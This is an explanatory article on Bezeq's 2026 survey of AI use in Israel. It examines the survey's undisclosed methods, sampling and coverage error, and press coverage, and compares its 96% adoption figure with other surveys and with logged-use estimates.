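# Bezeq's 2026 survey of AI use in Israel: 96% adoption, reliance on AI advice, and votes changed by AI-made content

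## What Bezeq's 2026 survey measured and how

Bezeq, an Israeli telecommunications company, publishes a yearly report on how people in Israel use the internet. The 13th edition came out on 30 November 2026. It is based mainly on a survey of 4,280 people aged 13 and over, and almost all of it concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Respondents reported which AI tools they use, how far they follow the tools' advice, and whether AI-made pictures and videos have ever fooled them. Here and below, an AI tool is a consumer program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that uses generative AI to produce text, images or other content on request.

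Three of the results made most of the headlines:

- 96% of respondents said they use AI tools, up from 92% in 2025.
- 34% said they accept an AI tool's recommendation even when they are not sure it is right.
- 13% said they changed their vote in an election after seeing an image, a video or a piece of information that later turned out to be AI-made.

The wording follows the two fullest accounts in Hebrew, *דוח האינטרנט של בזק 2026* (מנדזיצקי, 2026) on the technology site Gadgety and *לא רק כלי עבודה* (וולמן, 2026) on the news site ynet. How reliable the three sentences are depends on who answered the survey, how Bezeq found them and exactly what it asked. Little public information exists on these points.

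### The company behind the report

According to Bezeq's annual filing for investors, *Periodic Report 2025*, the Israeli government set up the company in 1980 to take over communications services from a ministry and privatised it over the following years, and its shares have traded on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange since 1990. A shorter investor notice, Bezeq (2026), gives the founding year as 1984. Zawya's *Israel's Bezeq reports jump in third-quarter profit, nears fibre network completion* describes Bezeq as the country's largest telecoms group. It sells fixed-line internet and telephony, its subsidiary Pelephone sells mobile service, and its subsidiary yes sells television. Under Israeli competition law, Bezeq is a declared monopoly in its main fields.

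Bezeq estimates that at the end of 2025 about 35% of retail internet customers bought their connection directly from it. Its estimated share of internet infrastructure was about 53%, which also counts the customers of rival providers that rent its lines. According to the filing, these are estimates because the cable company HOT and several smaller competitors do not publish their numbers. Internet Society's *Israel*, a country profile by a non-profit that tracks the state of the internet, lists Bezeq at 26%, one point ahead of its competitor Partner, and Pelephone separately at 6%.

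Bezeq, which published the survey, makes money from internet use. Internet services brought in about 2.03 billion shekels in 2025, nearly 46% of the revenue of its fixed-line business. In the same filing, Bezeq forecasts that AI will raise demand for fast connections and create "growth opportunities" for it. In October 2026, five weeks before the survey came out, Bezeq took journalists through its cable tunnels under Tel Aviv and told them that AI-related activity by private customers on its network had tripled in three months. According to Globes' *Bezeq* (2026), an article in the Israeli business daily about that tour, the company also wants to be seen as a developer of AI products.

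None of this makes the survey wrong, and several of its results make AI look bad. People follow advice they are not sure of, and half the users of AI agents (tools that carry out actions for the user, such as making a payment or editing a calendar, as well as answering) report that an agent has surprised them. But Bezeq gains from the impression that everybody in Israel now uses AI, which is a good reason to want to see its methods before relying on the numbers.

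### The design, as far as anyone outside knows it

Bezeq made the report with Kantar, a market-research company, and a smaller firm, Fireside AI. Gadgety's מנדזיצקי describes the 4,280 respondents as a "representative sample" of Israelis aged 13 and over. NEWSru.co.il's *96% израильтян пользуются инструментами ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Globes's coverage, adds that they included members of Arab society. Arab citizens are about a fifth of Israel's population, and a survey offered only in Hebrew would miss many of them. It is not public how many Arab respondents took part or whether they could answer in Arabic.

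The report's three headline figures all come from the survey, but the report also draws on Bezeq's own data. NEWSru.co.il quotes Bezeq's chief executive, Nir David, as saying that AI agents and systems now generate most internet traffic. That claim presumably comes from Bezeq's network, since survey respondents could not have known it. The same article cites a finding from the credit-card company Isracard about paying subscribers. A figure attributed to "the Bezeq report" may therefore be a share of people or a share of traffic, or it may come from Isracard's payment records.

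Beyond this the trail stops. Bezeq appears to have put out no page with the full results, no questionnaire and no note on methods. The following are not public:

- the wording of the questions, including what counted as "using AI" and over what period;
- the dates of the fieldwork, that is, when people answered;
- how Kantar or Fireside AI recruited respondents, and whether they answered online, by telephone or face to face;
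- whether and how the researchers weighted the answers, meaning that they counted some respondents for more and others for less so that the sample matched the population.

Without the question wording, nobody can tell whether the 96% includes people who tried ChatGPT once in 2024. The missing survey dates also make it hard to be sure which election the 13% had in mind.

A long questionnaire for 4,280 people would ordinarily go to an online panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. It is only a guess that Bezeq used one, and how to interpret the results depends heavily on whether it did.

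Other organisations that run surveys of this kind publish these details, and do so briefly. InternetNZ's *Background and approach* describes a yearly survey of internet use in New Zealand, with fieldwork from 25 November to 8 December 2025. The 1,003 respondents, all 18 or over, came from online panels belonging to Verian, formerly Kantar Public. The researchers set quotas and then weighted the answers by age, gender, region and ethnicity. A flash poll by the Israel Democracy Institute (2026), a research institute in Jerusalem, ends with a one-paragraph note on its methods. The note names the company that did the fieldwork and reports online interviews with adults aged 18 and over from 9 to 12 April 2026, 502 in Hebrew and 100 in Arabic. Bezeq surveyed seven times as many people as the institute but has published less about its methods.

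### Sampling error

A survey asks some people in order to learn about all of them, and the people it happens to pick will differ a little from the rest. The chance difference between a random sample's result and the result for the whole population is the sampling error. Pollsters usually express it as a 95% margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share who gave a certain answer and n is the number of people who answered. The product p(1 − p) measures how much a yes-or-no answer varies from person to person. It is largest when opinion splits evenly and shrinks as agreement grows. Dividing by n accounts for individual differences averaging out in a larger group, and the square root turns the result back into a share. The factor is 1.96 because about 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle.

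For the 96% figure, p(1 − p) is 0.96 × 0.04, or 0.0384. Dividing that by the sample size of 4,280 gives about 0.000009, and the square root of that is about 0.0030. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.0059, or about ±0.6 percentage points, so the range is 95.4% to 96.6%. If Bezeq drew many random samples of this size and calculated a range from each, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true share.

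If all 4,280 people answered the questions, the margins of error for the other two headline figures are ±1.4 points (for the 34%) and ±1.0 (for the 13%). The margin is largest when answers split evenly. For 1,003 people, that maximum is ±3.1 points, which matches InternetNZ's published margin. For 4,280 people it is ±1.5, so Bezeq's survey is very precise by this measure.

But the formula holds only for a random sample, in which everyone aged 13 and over in Israel was equally likely to be picked and those picked then answered. Members of an online panel chose to join it. Suppose that 90% of the population use AI tools but 96% of panel members do, because people who fill in web surveys for pocket money are at ease with computers. A survey of 4,280 panel members will give a figure close to 96%, with a margin of ±0.6 points, and that figure will be about six points too high. A survey of 40,000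 panel members will have a margin of ±0.2 points but will still be about six points too high, because a larger sample reduces only the random error.

Weighting helps correct imbalances that researchers know about. If the panel has too few women over 65, the answers of those who did respond can count for more. But weighting doesn't correct for differences that the weights leave out. For example, weighting by age, sex and region means using the answers of a retired woman in Haifa who belongs to an online panel to represent a neighbour of the same age who has never owned a computer, although the two plainly differ in their use of AI.

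### Coverage error

The neighbour is an example of a separate problem, coverage error, which is the distortion that arises when some groups had little or no chance of taking part. This error matters most in a survey about technology, because the people hardest to reach online are the ones who would have answered "no".

According to the Internet Society, about 88% of Israel's population went online at least once in a three-month period. If Bezeq's survey reached only people who are online, and people who are offline do not use AI tools, then 96% adoption among those online would be about 84% of the whole population. This is an illustration rather than a corrected estimate, because the 88% may cover different ages from Bezeq's survey and the Internet Society warns that methods of measurement vary by country. Most of the gap would disappear if Kantar interviewed people by telephone or at their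 doors. Still, a possible error of about ten points deserves more attention than the sampling margin of 0.6 points.

InternetNZ warns that its respondents do not represent the internet use and views of all New Zealanders because they completed the survey online, and that "New Zealanders" in its report means those who are online. "Israelis" in Bezeq's report may need the same caveat, but there is no way to know without learning how respondents were recruited.

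### Self-report

All three headline findings are based on what respondents said about their own behaviour, which nobody observed or logged. This matters more for some questions than others. Most people know whether they use ChatGPT. Whether they accept advice they are unsure of is harder to answer, because they have to generalise from many small occasions, most of them long forgotten. The vote question is harder still, because to answer it correctly a person must remember how they meant to vote before they saw the video, know that the video was AI-made, and judge that the video, rather than anything else in the campaign, changed their mind.

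Unlike survey answers, Bezeq's network data don't depend on anyone's memory. When the company reports that AI-related activity tripled in three months, it is describing traffic that its equipment recorded. But traffic measures the volume of data, so it could triple without a single new user if existing users made more videos or left agents running overnight.

### Shares of what?

Press accounts omit a percentage's base, the group it is a share of, more readily than any other detail, and the omission can change a figure greatly. Bezeq's survey found that 15% of people who use AI agents had let one transfer money or make a payment, according to Gadgety's מנדזיצקי. A day later, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *以色列 96% 民眾使用 AI 過半自律 Agent 卻曾擅自做主* (2026) gave the same 15% as a share of all AI users. Only 15% of respondents use agents, so the first version amounts to about 2% of Israelis aged 13 and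 over, and the second to about 14%. The base for the 13% in the vote finding is also unclear. The survey starts at age 13 and Israelis vote from 18, so the figure is presumably a share of adults or of voters, but the accounts refer only to respondents or Israelis.

The 96% is a share of people, since the survey questioned individuals. The most visible error in the coverage is in ynet, where וולמן wrote in both the summary and the opening line that AI chatbots had reached 96% of Israeli *households*. The same article later compares this with 48% "of the public" in 2023, which is a share of people. The other accounts refer to people throughout. The headline of חתן (2026), *ה"השתלטות" הטכנולוגית הושלמה*, which Globes ran in its marketing and advertising section, gives the figure as 96% of Israelis, and NEWSru.co.il more precisely reports 96% of the Israelis who took part. Bezeq does use households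 to count the reach of its fibre network.

A household counts as using AI if any one of its members does, so the share of households using AI is usually well above the share of people. If every household had three members and each person independently had a 66% chance of using AI, the chance that none of the three used it would be 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34, or about 4%. So 96% of households would use AI even though about a third of people did not. The real gap would be smaller, because people who live together tend to pick up each other's habits. But ynet's opening line, read literally, is still a weaker claim than the one Bezeq made.

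Coverage of the other two findings mostly makes them sound more dramatic. Gadgety's מנדזיצקי writes that people accept recommendations when they are "not sure" of them, while וולמן writes that they doubt the recommendations are correct, which is a stronger admission. The summary line of *דו"ח בזק* (2026), on the popular Israeli news portal Walla, describes the vote finding as a change in "voting patterns", and Gadgety's page title says 13% of Israelis changed their vote "because of fake AI". The finding concerns pictures, videos and information that people only later learned were AI-made, but a hurried reader who misses the word "fake" may think it is about chatbots advising people how to vote.

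## How the results have been read

Most of the press read the survey's percentages as a sign of growing dependence on AI, while Bezeq's own managers read the same percentages as a sign of relief and efficiency. Other figures in the survey suggest growing wariness. These readings describe overlapping groups of Israelis. 71% of respondents said AI makes decisions easier for them, and 71% said they are more suspicious of the information they come across. If both are shares of all respondents, they add up to 142%, so at least 42% gave both answers, or about 59% of those who find decisions easier.

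### Growing dependence

וולמן's article on ynet, whose headline refers to a "worrying dependence" on AI, suggested that Israelis may rely too much on the tools' recommendations. It described the 13% who reported changing their vote as the most worrying result. מנדזיצקי wrote in Gadgety that Israelis entrust decisions and money to AI, and put the figures on advice under a subheading about people giving up their own judgement. Walla went further, with a headline about AI taking over Israelis' lives, from their relationships to the ballot box.

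The case for this view rests on how quickly AI use has grown and how much people now rely on it. Bezeq reported that daily or almost daily use rose from 4% in 2023 to 58% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 43% said they would sometimes rather rely on an AI tool's recommendation than decide alone, 42% said they settle for the first answer without looking into it, and a third said they accept advice they are unsure of.

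NEWSru.co.il reported two less prominent results that are better evidence of dependence than any of these. A third of respondents think talking to AI makes them sleep less, and a third think it takes time away from family and friends. Continuing to use something despite believing it does harm is closer to what people ordinarily mean by dependence than frequent use, which may only mean that the thing is useful. However, Bezeq has not published how much sleep or family time respondents think they lose.

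According to Gadgety's article, 43% prefer that AI decide in their place "in certain situations". The page's description for search engines omits that qualifier, which makes the finding look stronger than it is. A person who lets ChatGPT pick a restaurant but would never ask it about a mortgage could honestly agree with the qualified statement.

A study of Israeli students shows what a survey would need to measure to tell dependence from heavy use. Israel Hayom's *New study finds nearly 1 in 5 Israeli students highly dependent* (2026) reports that four researchers at Western Galilee College sorted 478 students into four profiles by their skill with AI, their reliance on it and their study habits. Students in two of the profiles were highly skilled. Those in the first, 32.6% of all the students, used AI in a controlled way and had good study habits and confidence in their own ability. Those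 in the second, 18.4%, relied on AI more, reported emotional dependence on it, managed their time badly and had little confidence in themselves. So about 36% of the highly skilled students were dependent.

A student from either group could appear in Bezeq's published figures simply as a daily AI user. Miriam Sarid, one of the researchers, warns that for some students AI becomes "a shortcut that bypasses thought". But the study compared students without following them over time, so it can't show whether relying on AI harms study habits or whether students with poor habits turn to AI. Students also don't represent everyone aged 13 and over.

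### Relief and efficiency

Respondents also reported benefits from using AI. Besides the 71% who find decisions easier, 64% are more satisfied with decisions they made with AI's help, and nearly 80% estimate that it saves them time. Tali Poleg, Bezeq's deputy chief executive for marketing, sees a benefit even in the result that alarmed the press, that people accept advice they are unsure of. According to NEWSru.co.il, she says they do so because it lifts the burden of making the decision.

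Her explanation makes sense. Most decisions are small, and few people have the time or knowledge to compare six washing machines properly. A tool that gives a decent answer in ten seconds is useful even if a better answer exists. People may also be using AI more because it has improved. In the survey, 63% of respondents think their tool got better over the past year at understanding them without extra explanation. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis use AI for everything from medicine to news, but rarely fact-check* reports similar findings from a November 2026 study by the Samuel Neaman Institute, Shenkar, Wikimedia Israel and the Israel Internet Association, in which 73% called AI's effect on how they search and learn positive.

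These are all impressions, though. Nobody timed the respondents, and the published figure doesn't show how much time AI saved them. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to the quality of a decision, since someone who took bad financial advice may be happy with it until the money is gone. Poleg's account explains why people accept doubtful advice, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Another result, that 45% find it easy to pass some of the responsibility for a mistake to AI, fits her account well but could equally be read as a sign of worrying dependence.

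Nir David, Bezeq's chief executive, contrasts today's internet, where he says most traffic comes from AI, with that of a year or two ago, which was mainly a place to get information. David has a business interest in AI agents. In October he told journalists that they receive nearly all of Bezeq's service calls, though Globes notes that he gave no figure for how many they resolve without a human. A day after the survey came out, he announced that a digital representative would replace the keypad menu on Bezeq's phone line from January, and named server farms among the businesses Bezeq might buy, as אהרון (2026) reports in *מנכ"ל בזק*.

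Another of David's remarks is harder to reconcile with relief. He said that parents are steering their children towards work outside the office, and that the wish to see them in high-tech had fallen by 20%. 商傳媒 reports that 39% of parents now want a high-tech career for their children, down from 58% in 2021, which is a fall of 19 percentage points, or about a third. The published figures don't show how much of the fall is due to AI, but parents who expect software to do office work efficiently have an obvious reason to prefer another career for their children.

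### Do AI agents generate most traffic?

David's statement about traffic may be true or badly wrong, depending on what one counts. Fortune (2026) reported in July that bots, programs that visit websites automatically, made up more than half of web traffic. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had predicted in March that this would not happen until the end of 2027. In Israel, humans make up 46% of web traffic, according to an estimate by the cybersecurity firm Imperva cited in Ynetnews' *Malicious AI bots account for more than a third of Israel's Internet*.

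So far this supports David. But according to the headline, malicious bots account for more than a third of Israeli traffic, which leaves at most about a fifth for all harmless bots. And according to a benchmark report quoted by Fortune, 67.5% of AI-driven traffic comes from crawlers that collect training data for AI models. Very little of this traffic need come from Israelis asking an agent to do something.

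Counts of web traffic also usually measure requests, which software makes much faster than people do. NewsX, reporting on Cloudflare's data, adds that people still account for most of the time spent online. Video probably makes up most of the data that Bezeq's cables carry. A January 2026 article in The Jerusalem Post puts video and streaming at 77% of home and mobile browsing in Israel. If that is a share of data, AI accounted for at most 23% at the time, and surely much less.

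If AI made up 2% of the data on Bezeq's network, the tripling that the company reported in October would bring it to about 6%. To overtake all other traffic, it would have to grow more than 49-fold while the other 98% stayed the same. David gave no figure with his remark, and he may have meant the number of requests rather than the amount of data. His more modest claim from October is easier to believe. He said that total traffic used to double every two and a half to three years and that AI is making it grow faster.

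### Growing wariness

No reporter or Bezeq manager seems to treat wariness as the main lesson of the survey. 商傳媒 comes closest, with a description of a crisis of trust surfacing behind the rapid rise in dependence. מנדזיצקי gives one set of results the title "information paranoia" and writes that the spread of AI-made content has worn down public trust in general, but puts this well below the news about decisions and money. The figures themselves would support a stronger story:

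- 23% do not trust AI's answers, up from 17% in 2025, and only about 15% trust the tools fully.
- 73% feel they have to verify information themselves more than before, and 71% are more suspicious of what they see.
- 82% think fake AI content could distort people's sense of reality, and 80% fear that false information from AI will later pass as credible.
- 74% think the authoritative tone of AI's answers can create an illusion.
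- 78% say that even someone presenting true information now has to work harder to prove it.

Israelis seem far from gullible on these numbers. Distrust of AI's answers grew by about a third in one year, as more people used the tools daily and had a chance to judge them. People who distrust the answers now outnumber those who fully trust the tools by about three to two. The last item in the list also describes a real harm to honest people, since a genuine video of a politician taking a bribe is less convincing if viewers assume it could be fake.

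But only the distrust figure compares two surveys. The 73% and the 71% come from asking people in 2026 whether they had changed, and many will say yes after a year of news about fakes. It is also easy to agree that fakes *could* distort reality. People are less cautious in practice. If the 73% who feel they must verify more and the 42% who settle for the first answer are both shares of all respondents, at least 15% belong to both groups. The study in The Jerusalem Post found a similar gap, as 53% were aware that AI can produce incorrect information but only 38% check its answers against other sources.

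### How use and distrust can rise together

Use of AI and distrust of its answers both rose between 2025 and 2026. Newcomers may explain part of the rise in distrust, since anyone who held out until 2026 was probably a sceptic, but there are too few of them to explain all of it. In 商傳媒's version, the 23% who distrust AI's answers are a share of AI users. If the 17% in 2025 was too, then 15.6 of every 100 Israelis used AI and distrusted its answers that year (17% of 92), and 22.1 did in 2026 (23% of 96). Even if all four newcomers were distrustful and nobody gave up AI, the total would have reached only 19.6. On these figures, at least two people in every hundred lost their trust in AI and kept using it, and more did if some of the newcomers trusted it.

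Experience is a likelier explanation, since somebody who asks a chatbot ten questions a day will catch it in a mistake sooner than somebody who asks one a month. In the November study, young people used AI much more than older people and knew more about its limits, as טרבלסי חדד (2026) reports in *78% שואלים על בריאות, רק 25% כותבים קוד*. Among people aged 18 to 34, 61% knew that AI can give wrong information, compared with 41% of those aged 55 and over.

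The same study suggests that trust in AI develops mainly through experience. Among daily users, 49% trusted AI tools, almost as many as trusted Wikipedia (53%). Regular users can learn both that a tool is usually right and that it is sometimes wrong. But the researchers compared different people at one point in time, and young and old people differ in more than their use of AI. The gap between Jewish and Arab respondents is even wider (59% against 29%), and differences in AI use may not explain all of it.

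People can also use a tool sensibly without trusting it much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool saves ten minutes when it is right and wastes twenty when it is wrong. A user who believes it is right 80% of the time expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes per question. If that estimate drops to 70%, the expected gain is 7 − 6 = 1 minute, so the user trusts the tool less but still has reason to use it. If each mistake wasted an hour, the same user would expect to lose time even at 80%, and should check the answer or ask somebody else. Answers to a general question about trust therefore predict little about use, because use depends heavily on the consequences of a mistake.

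The 71% in Bezeq's survey are more suspicious of the information that reaches them, which includes videos on social media and messages from relatives, so much of their suspicion isn't directed at chatbots. Some of them may well use AI more as a result, for example by asking Gemini whether a video is real.

### The facts in dispute

How worried or pleased one should be depends on four factual questions, and figures about feelings can't settle them.

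- How many Israelis use AI, and how deeply? If many of the 96% hardly ever use it, talk of national dependence is premature, and so is talk of a national gain in efficiency.
- Is it a mistake to accept advice one doubts? If the tools are right more often than the people who consult them, the 34% who go along with doubtful advice may be acting sensibly, and the relief that Poleg describes does little harm. If the tools are wrong in just those cases where people have doubts, וולמן's alarm is justified.
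- Did votes move? 商傳媒 takes the 13% as proof that fake content has already interfered with democratic decisions. Self-reports alone can't prove that, and the effect on the result of an election also depends on whether the changes favoured one side.
- How much control do people hand over? Asking for advice leaves the last step to the person, while an agent with a payment method can take that step itself. Only 6% have connected one so far, but Bezeq expects a jump next year and, according to חתן, compares the present to the early days of Google Pay.

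## Whether 96% of Israelis use AI

Bezeq's survey and others show that nearly all Israelis whom pollsters can reach online have used some AI tool. The 96% figure is probably several points too high for the population as a whole. Estimates based on logged computer use are far lower, at 38%, at least partly because they measure something narrower.

### From 48% to 96% in three years

Bezeq found that 48% of respondents used AI in 2023, 69% in 2024, 92% in 2025 and 96% in 2026, according to מנדזיצקי. The share of non-users fell from about half the sample to 4%, or some 170 people in the latest survey.

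The rise from 92% to 96% might in principle be a matter of chance. The margin for a change between two surveys is wider than the margin for either one, because both results vary:

margin of the change = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in 2025 and 2026, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. Press accounts of the new report don't give the 2025 sample size. If it was also 4,280, the margin is ±1.0 points. If it was 1,000, the margin is ±1.8 points. A four-point rise would fall within the margin only if the 2025 survey had fewer than about 180 respondents, so sampling error alone is a poor explanation for the rise.

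A change in the wording or in the source of respondents could still have produced the rise. Nobody outside Bezeq can tell whether the wording stayed the same without seeing the questionnaires. A change in the ages covered would matter little. Even if Bezeq had surveyed only adults in 2025 and then added teenagers who made up a tenth of the 2026 sample and all used AI, the share of adults using AI in 2026 would still have been 95.6%.

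The 23-point jump from 2024 to 2025 is harder to explain. It means about three in four people who did not use AI in 2024 had started a year later. That could have happened, since the tools improved quickly and were added to programs people already had. But the figure would also have jumped if Bezeq had started counting more things as AI.

An outside survey supports Bezeq's figure for 2025. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that 11% of Israelis said they used no AI services in that year's index of online services by the Israel Internet Association, a non-profit. That means about 89% did use them, three points below Bezeq's 2025 figure. There is no such check on Bezeq's 69% for 2024, so the speed of the increase is unconfirmed.

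### What Bezeq seems to count as AI

The list of popular tools suggests that Bezeq's definition of AI use is broad. According to NEWSru.co.il, Claude and Canva share third and fourth place, with about 20% each. Canva is a design program with AI features, and many people use it for tasks such as laying out birthday invitations. It is unknown whether they had to use the AI features to count as AI users.

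The average AI user in the survey uses 3.3 tools. The shares for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Canva add up to about 176%, or fewer than 1.8 tools per person, so nearly half of the tools people use must be ones the press did not list. Respondents probably chose from a long list, and a longer list raises the share of people who have used at least one tool on it.

This could easily account for the last few percentage points of the 96%. If people chose ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude independently of one another, about 8% (0.30 × 0.36 × 0.78) would use none of the three and 92% would use at least one. The real overlap is unknown, but some of Bezeq's AI users may never have used a chatbot.

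### Two surveys that disagree about ChatGPT

The Israel Internet Association's next report, "Israel Digital Trends 2026", has very different results for ChatGPT. The Geocartography Research Institute did the survey in May 2026. CTech's *ChatGPT reaches 88% usage in Israel, beating Instagram* (2026) gives results for Jewish and Arab respondents and for age groups from 18–34 to 55 and over, which suggests a sample of adults from both populations. The article omits the number of respondents and how Geocartography found them, so this survey is no easier to check than Bezeq's.

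In the association's survey, 88% of respondents used ChatGPT, up three points from 2025. The share was 90% among those aged 18 to 34 and 82% among those 55 and over. By contrast, Bezeq's survey found that ChatGPT use fell from 76% to 70%.

The association's rise may be due to chance. If each year's survey had 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for the change would be ±3.0 points, so use may have been flat. Bezeq's six-point fall is too large to be due to chance unless its 2025 sample was tiny, and sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap of 18 points.

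The difference in ages makes the gap harder to explain. Bezeq included teenagers, 82% of whom use ChatGPT, compared with 70% of all respondents. Without them, Bezeq's figure would be slightly lower and the gap slightly wider.

Recruitment is unlikely to explain the difference either. If Bezeq had recruited people who use digital technology less, its figure for any AI use should also have been low, but it is higher than the association's was a year earlier. A move from ChatGPT to Gemini between May and Bezeq's fieldwork would lower ChatGPT's share but raise Gemini's, and Bezeq's figure for Gemini is nine points below the association's.

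The remaining explanation is the question itself, and a comparison with Facebook supports it. Bezeq found that 71% of adults used Facebook in 2026, while the association found 90%. This 19-point gap is almost the same as the one for ChatGPT, so the association seems to get higher figures for online services in general, not only for AI.

Asking about each service separately could produce such a difference. The association reports both overall and daily use for every service, so it presumably asked how often people use each one and counted everyone who did not answer "never" as a user. If Bezeq showed a list and asked people to mark what they use, someone who opens ChatGPT once a month might well leave it unmarked. People generally mark fewer items on a list than they confirm when an interviewer asks about each one.

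This would also explain the opposite trends. If someone moves to Gemini but still opens ChatGPT now and then, the association still counts them as a ChatGPT user, but Bezeq may no longer do so. Daily use of ChatGPT did fall in the association's survey, from 46% to 35%, while overall use held up.

But the gap also grew suspiciously fast between 2025 and 2026, from 9 points to 18 for ChatGPT and from 11 to 19 for Facebook. Occasional users would explain this only if people had cut down on both services in the same year. Otherwise, one of the two surveys probably changed its question or its sample. If Bezeq's did, its 92% and 96% figures are not directly comparable.

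Bezeq's 96% total is compatible with the association's figure. If 88% of adults use ChatGPT, then at least 88% use some AI tool. The dispute is only over how many AI users use ChatGPT.

### Who is missing

Both surveys may suffer from coverage error. The Israel Democracy Institute's *סקרים, סוקרים ומה שביניהם* (2026), a summary of a June conference of pollsters, describes in detail which Israelis are hard to reach.

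Ultra-Orthodox Jews are the clearest example of a group that internet panels underrepresent. Only about 36% of them have an active email address. Some use filtered internet services, which may block the link to a survey unless the pollster arranges access with the provider. Many carry "kosher" phones, which have restricted functions, and calling these numbers at random does not ensure a fair sample of the different communities either. Some pollsters buy the phone books of particular communities instead.

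People who are hard to survey this way are also unlikely to use AI. Suppose that one in ten Israelis aged 13 and over is ultra-Orthodox, that Bezeq reached only the ultra-Orthodox who have email, and that those without email don't use AI. The survey would then have missed 6.4% of this population, and the true share of AI users would be about 90%. This is close to a worst case, since a person can use a chatbot without an email address.

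In the association's 2025 index, only 15% of religious and ultra-Orthodox Jews used no AI, but this doesn't settle the matter because the figure combines two groups with very different habits. The combined group includes both a religious Zionist software engineer and a yeshiva student with a filtered phone, and an online survey would reach the engineer far more easily.

Older people affect the total more because there are more of them. In the November 2026 study of 1,226 Jewish and Arab adults that טרבלסי חדד described, nearly three in four people aged 55 and over used AI at least occasionally. That is hard to reconcile with 96% overall. If a quarter of Israelis aged 13 and over are 55 or older, at least 84% of that group must use AI for the total to reach 96%, even if every younger person does.

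The association's figure for people 55 and over, 82%, counts only ChatGPT and is much closer to the rate that Bezeq's 96% requires. The two surveys of older people were half a year apart, and the later one has the lower figure, so growth cannot explain the difference. They may have reached different kinds of older people. Pollsters at the conference considered the telephone better than the internet for reaching older, Arab and ultra-Orthodox respondents. They also warned that Hebrew-language panels miss many immigrants, including people over 55 who came long ago.

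For Arab citizens, even the direction of the error is uncertain. According to the conference summary, Arab society is four to five years behind the general population in its digital habits. Yet in the 2025 index, 74% of Arab respondents used AI regularly and 9% didn't use it at all, compared with 66% and 11% of Jewish respondents. AI may have spread differently from earlier technologies, perhaps because chatbots answer in Arabic for free, or the index may have reached the most connected part of Arab society. Pollsters also find that some Arab subgroups answer surveys far more readily than others, which distorts the results unless weighting corrects for it. Bedouin in the Negev desert, for instance, are best reached by interviewers who visit them at home.

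The illustrative estimate of 84% for the whole population, based on the Internet Society's figure for Israelis online, already allows for many of the older and ultra-Orthodox people described here. Adding up the corrections would therefore count them twice. The best guess seems to be that almost nine in ten Israelis aged 13 and over have used AI.

### What official surveys find

An official survey of individuals could replace that guess, but Israel does not seem to have one. Its Central Bureau of Statistics surveys businesses about AI use instead. The bureau's *אימוץ בינה מלאכותית במגזר העסקי* describes a first round in June 2025, of 1,755 businesses with more than ten employees, and a second in March 2026. In the first round, 28% of businesses had used AI in the previous six months, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Business Adoption of AI in Israel*, and 32% of employees worked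 in such businesses.

Surveys of workers produce a much higher figure. The Bank of Israel's *סקר ראשון מסוגו אודות שימוש ב-AI בקרב עובדים בישראל* (2026) reports that 57% of workers use AI at work at least once a week. The year between the surveys explains part of the difference. But the bank found that much of this use relies on free tools, and a manager who answers for the firm may not know that employees use them. Neither survey contradicts Bezeq's, which also covers teenagers, pensioners and use at home.

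Official surveys of individuals in other countries give far lower figures than 96%:

- **Bulgaria:** 22.5% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, according to Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute's *ICT usage in households and by individuals*. Its staff visited randomly selected households between April and June and interviewed 8,421 people face to face. The share was 50% at ages 16 to 24 and 3.3% at 65 to 74.
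- **Estonia:** nearly half the population used AI in 2025, according to Statistics Estonia's *Nearly half the people in Estonia use artificial intelligence* (2025), although 95% of households had an internet connection.
- **Saudi Arabia:** 45.2% of internet users used AI tools in 2026, more than twice the share of the year before, as Okaz (2026) reported from the communications regulator's yearly report. The share was 55.7% at ages 20 to 29 and 14.8% at 60 to 74.

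These surveys differ too much to show that Israelis are twice as likely as Saudis or Estonians to use AI. The Bulgarian and Estonian surveys are more than a year older than Bezeq's, and AI use grew quickly in that year. The Saudi figure excludes people who are offline, which should raise it. Bulgaria's institute defined generative AI as a tool that creates new content such as text, images or code. Its survey covers at most the last 12 months, while the period Bezeq's covers is unknown.

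How the Bulgarian institute found people matters at least as much. Its interviewers met people whom an online survey would have missed, and 6.3% said they did not use AI tools because they did not know such tools existed. Israel is richer and has a large technology industry, so it would surely come out well above Bulgaria in a survey of the same design, but it is doubtful that it would reach 96%.

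### Why logged use is so much lower

Microsoft estimates AI use from computer activity rather than a survey. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 38.1% of Israelis aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 36.1% in the second half of 2025. Israel ranked 13th worldwide, behind Belgium and ahead of Switzerland. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%, well below Bezeq's 96% for Israel.

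Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They use data from Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect it to find the share of users who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. They multiply this share by an estimate of how many working-age people have a computer or tablet. They then add phone use, which they do not observe, by assuming that AI use is divided between phones and computers in the same way as general web traffic.

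An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. If 25% of Windows users visit AI sites and 90% of people have a computer, then 22.5% of the population use AI on a computer. If phones carry 0.8 times as much web traffic as computers, the estimate for phones is 0.8 × 22.5%, or 18%. If using AI on a computer and using it on a phone are independent, 0.225 × 0.18, or about 4%, of people do both. The result is 22.5 + 18 − 4, or roughly 36%.

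Such an estimate can come out below a survey for several reasons:

- A log records only the AI sites on its list. In the November study, 55% of Israelis read the AI summaries in search engines, and such people may well tell a pollster that they use AI.
- People who use ChatGPT only on their phones never appear in Windows data. If Israelis use AI on their phones more than they browse the web there, the correction for phones is too small.
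- The log covers a fixed period, while a survey respondent may be thinking of something they tried last year.
- Where few users share their data, Misra and colleagues mix the country's result with the global average, which pulls a country with high use down. If Israelis share data half as often as the average, for example, the global figure makes up half of the input.
- People who answer surveys about technology may be keener on it than the rest, and some may say yes because using AI seems normal or modern.

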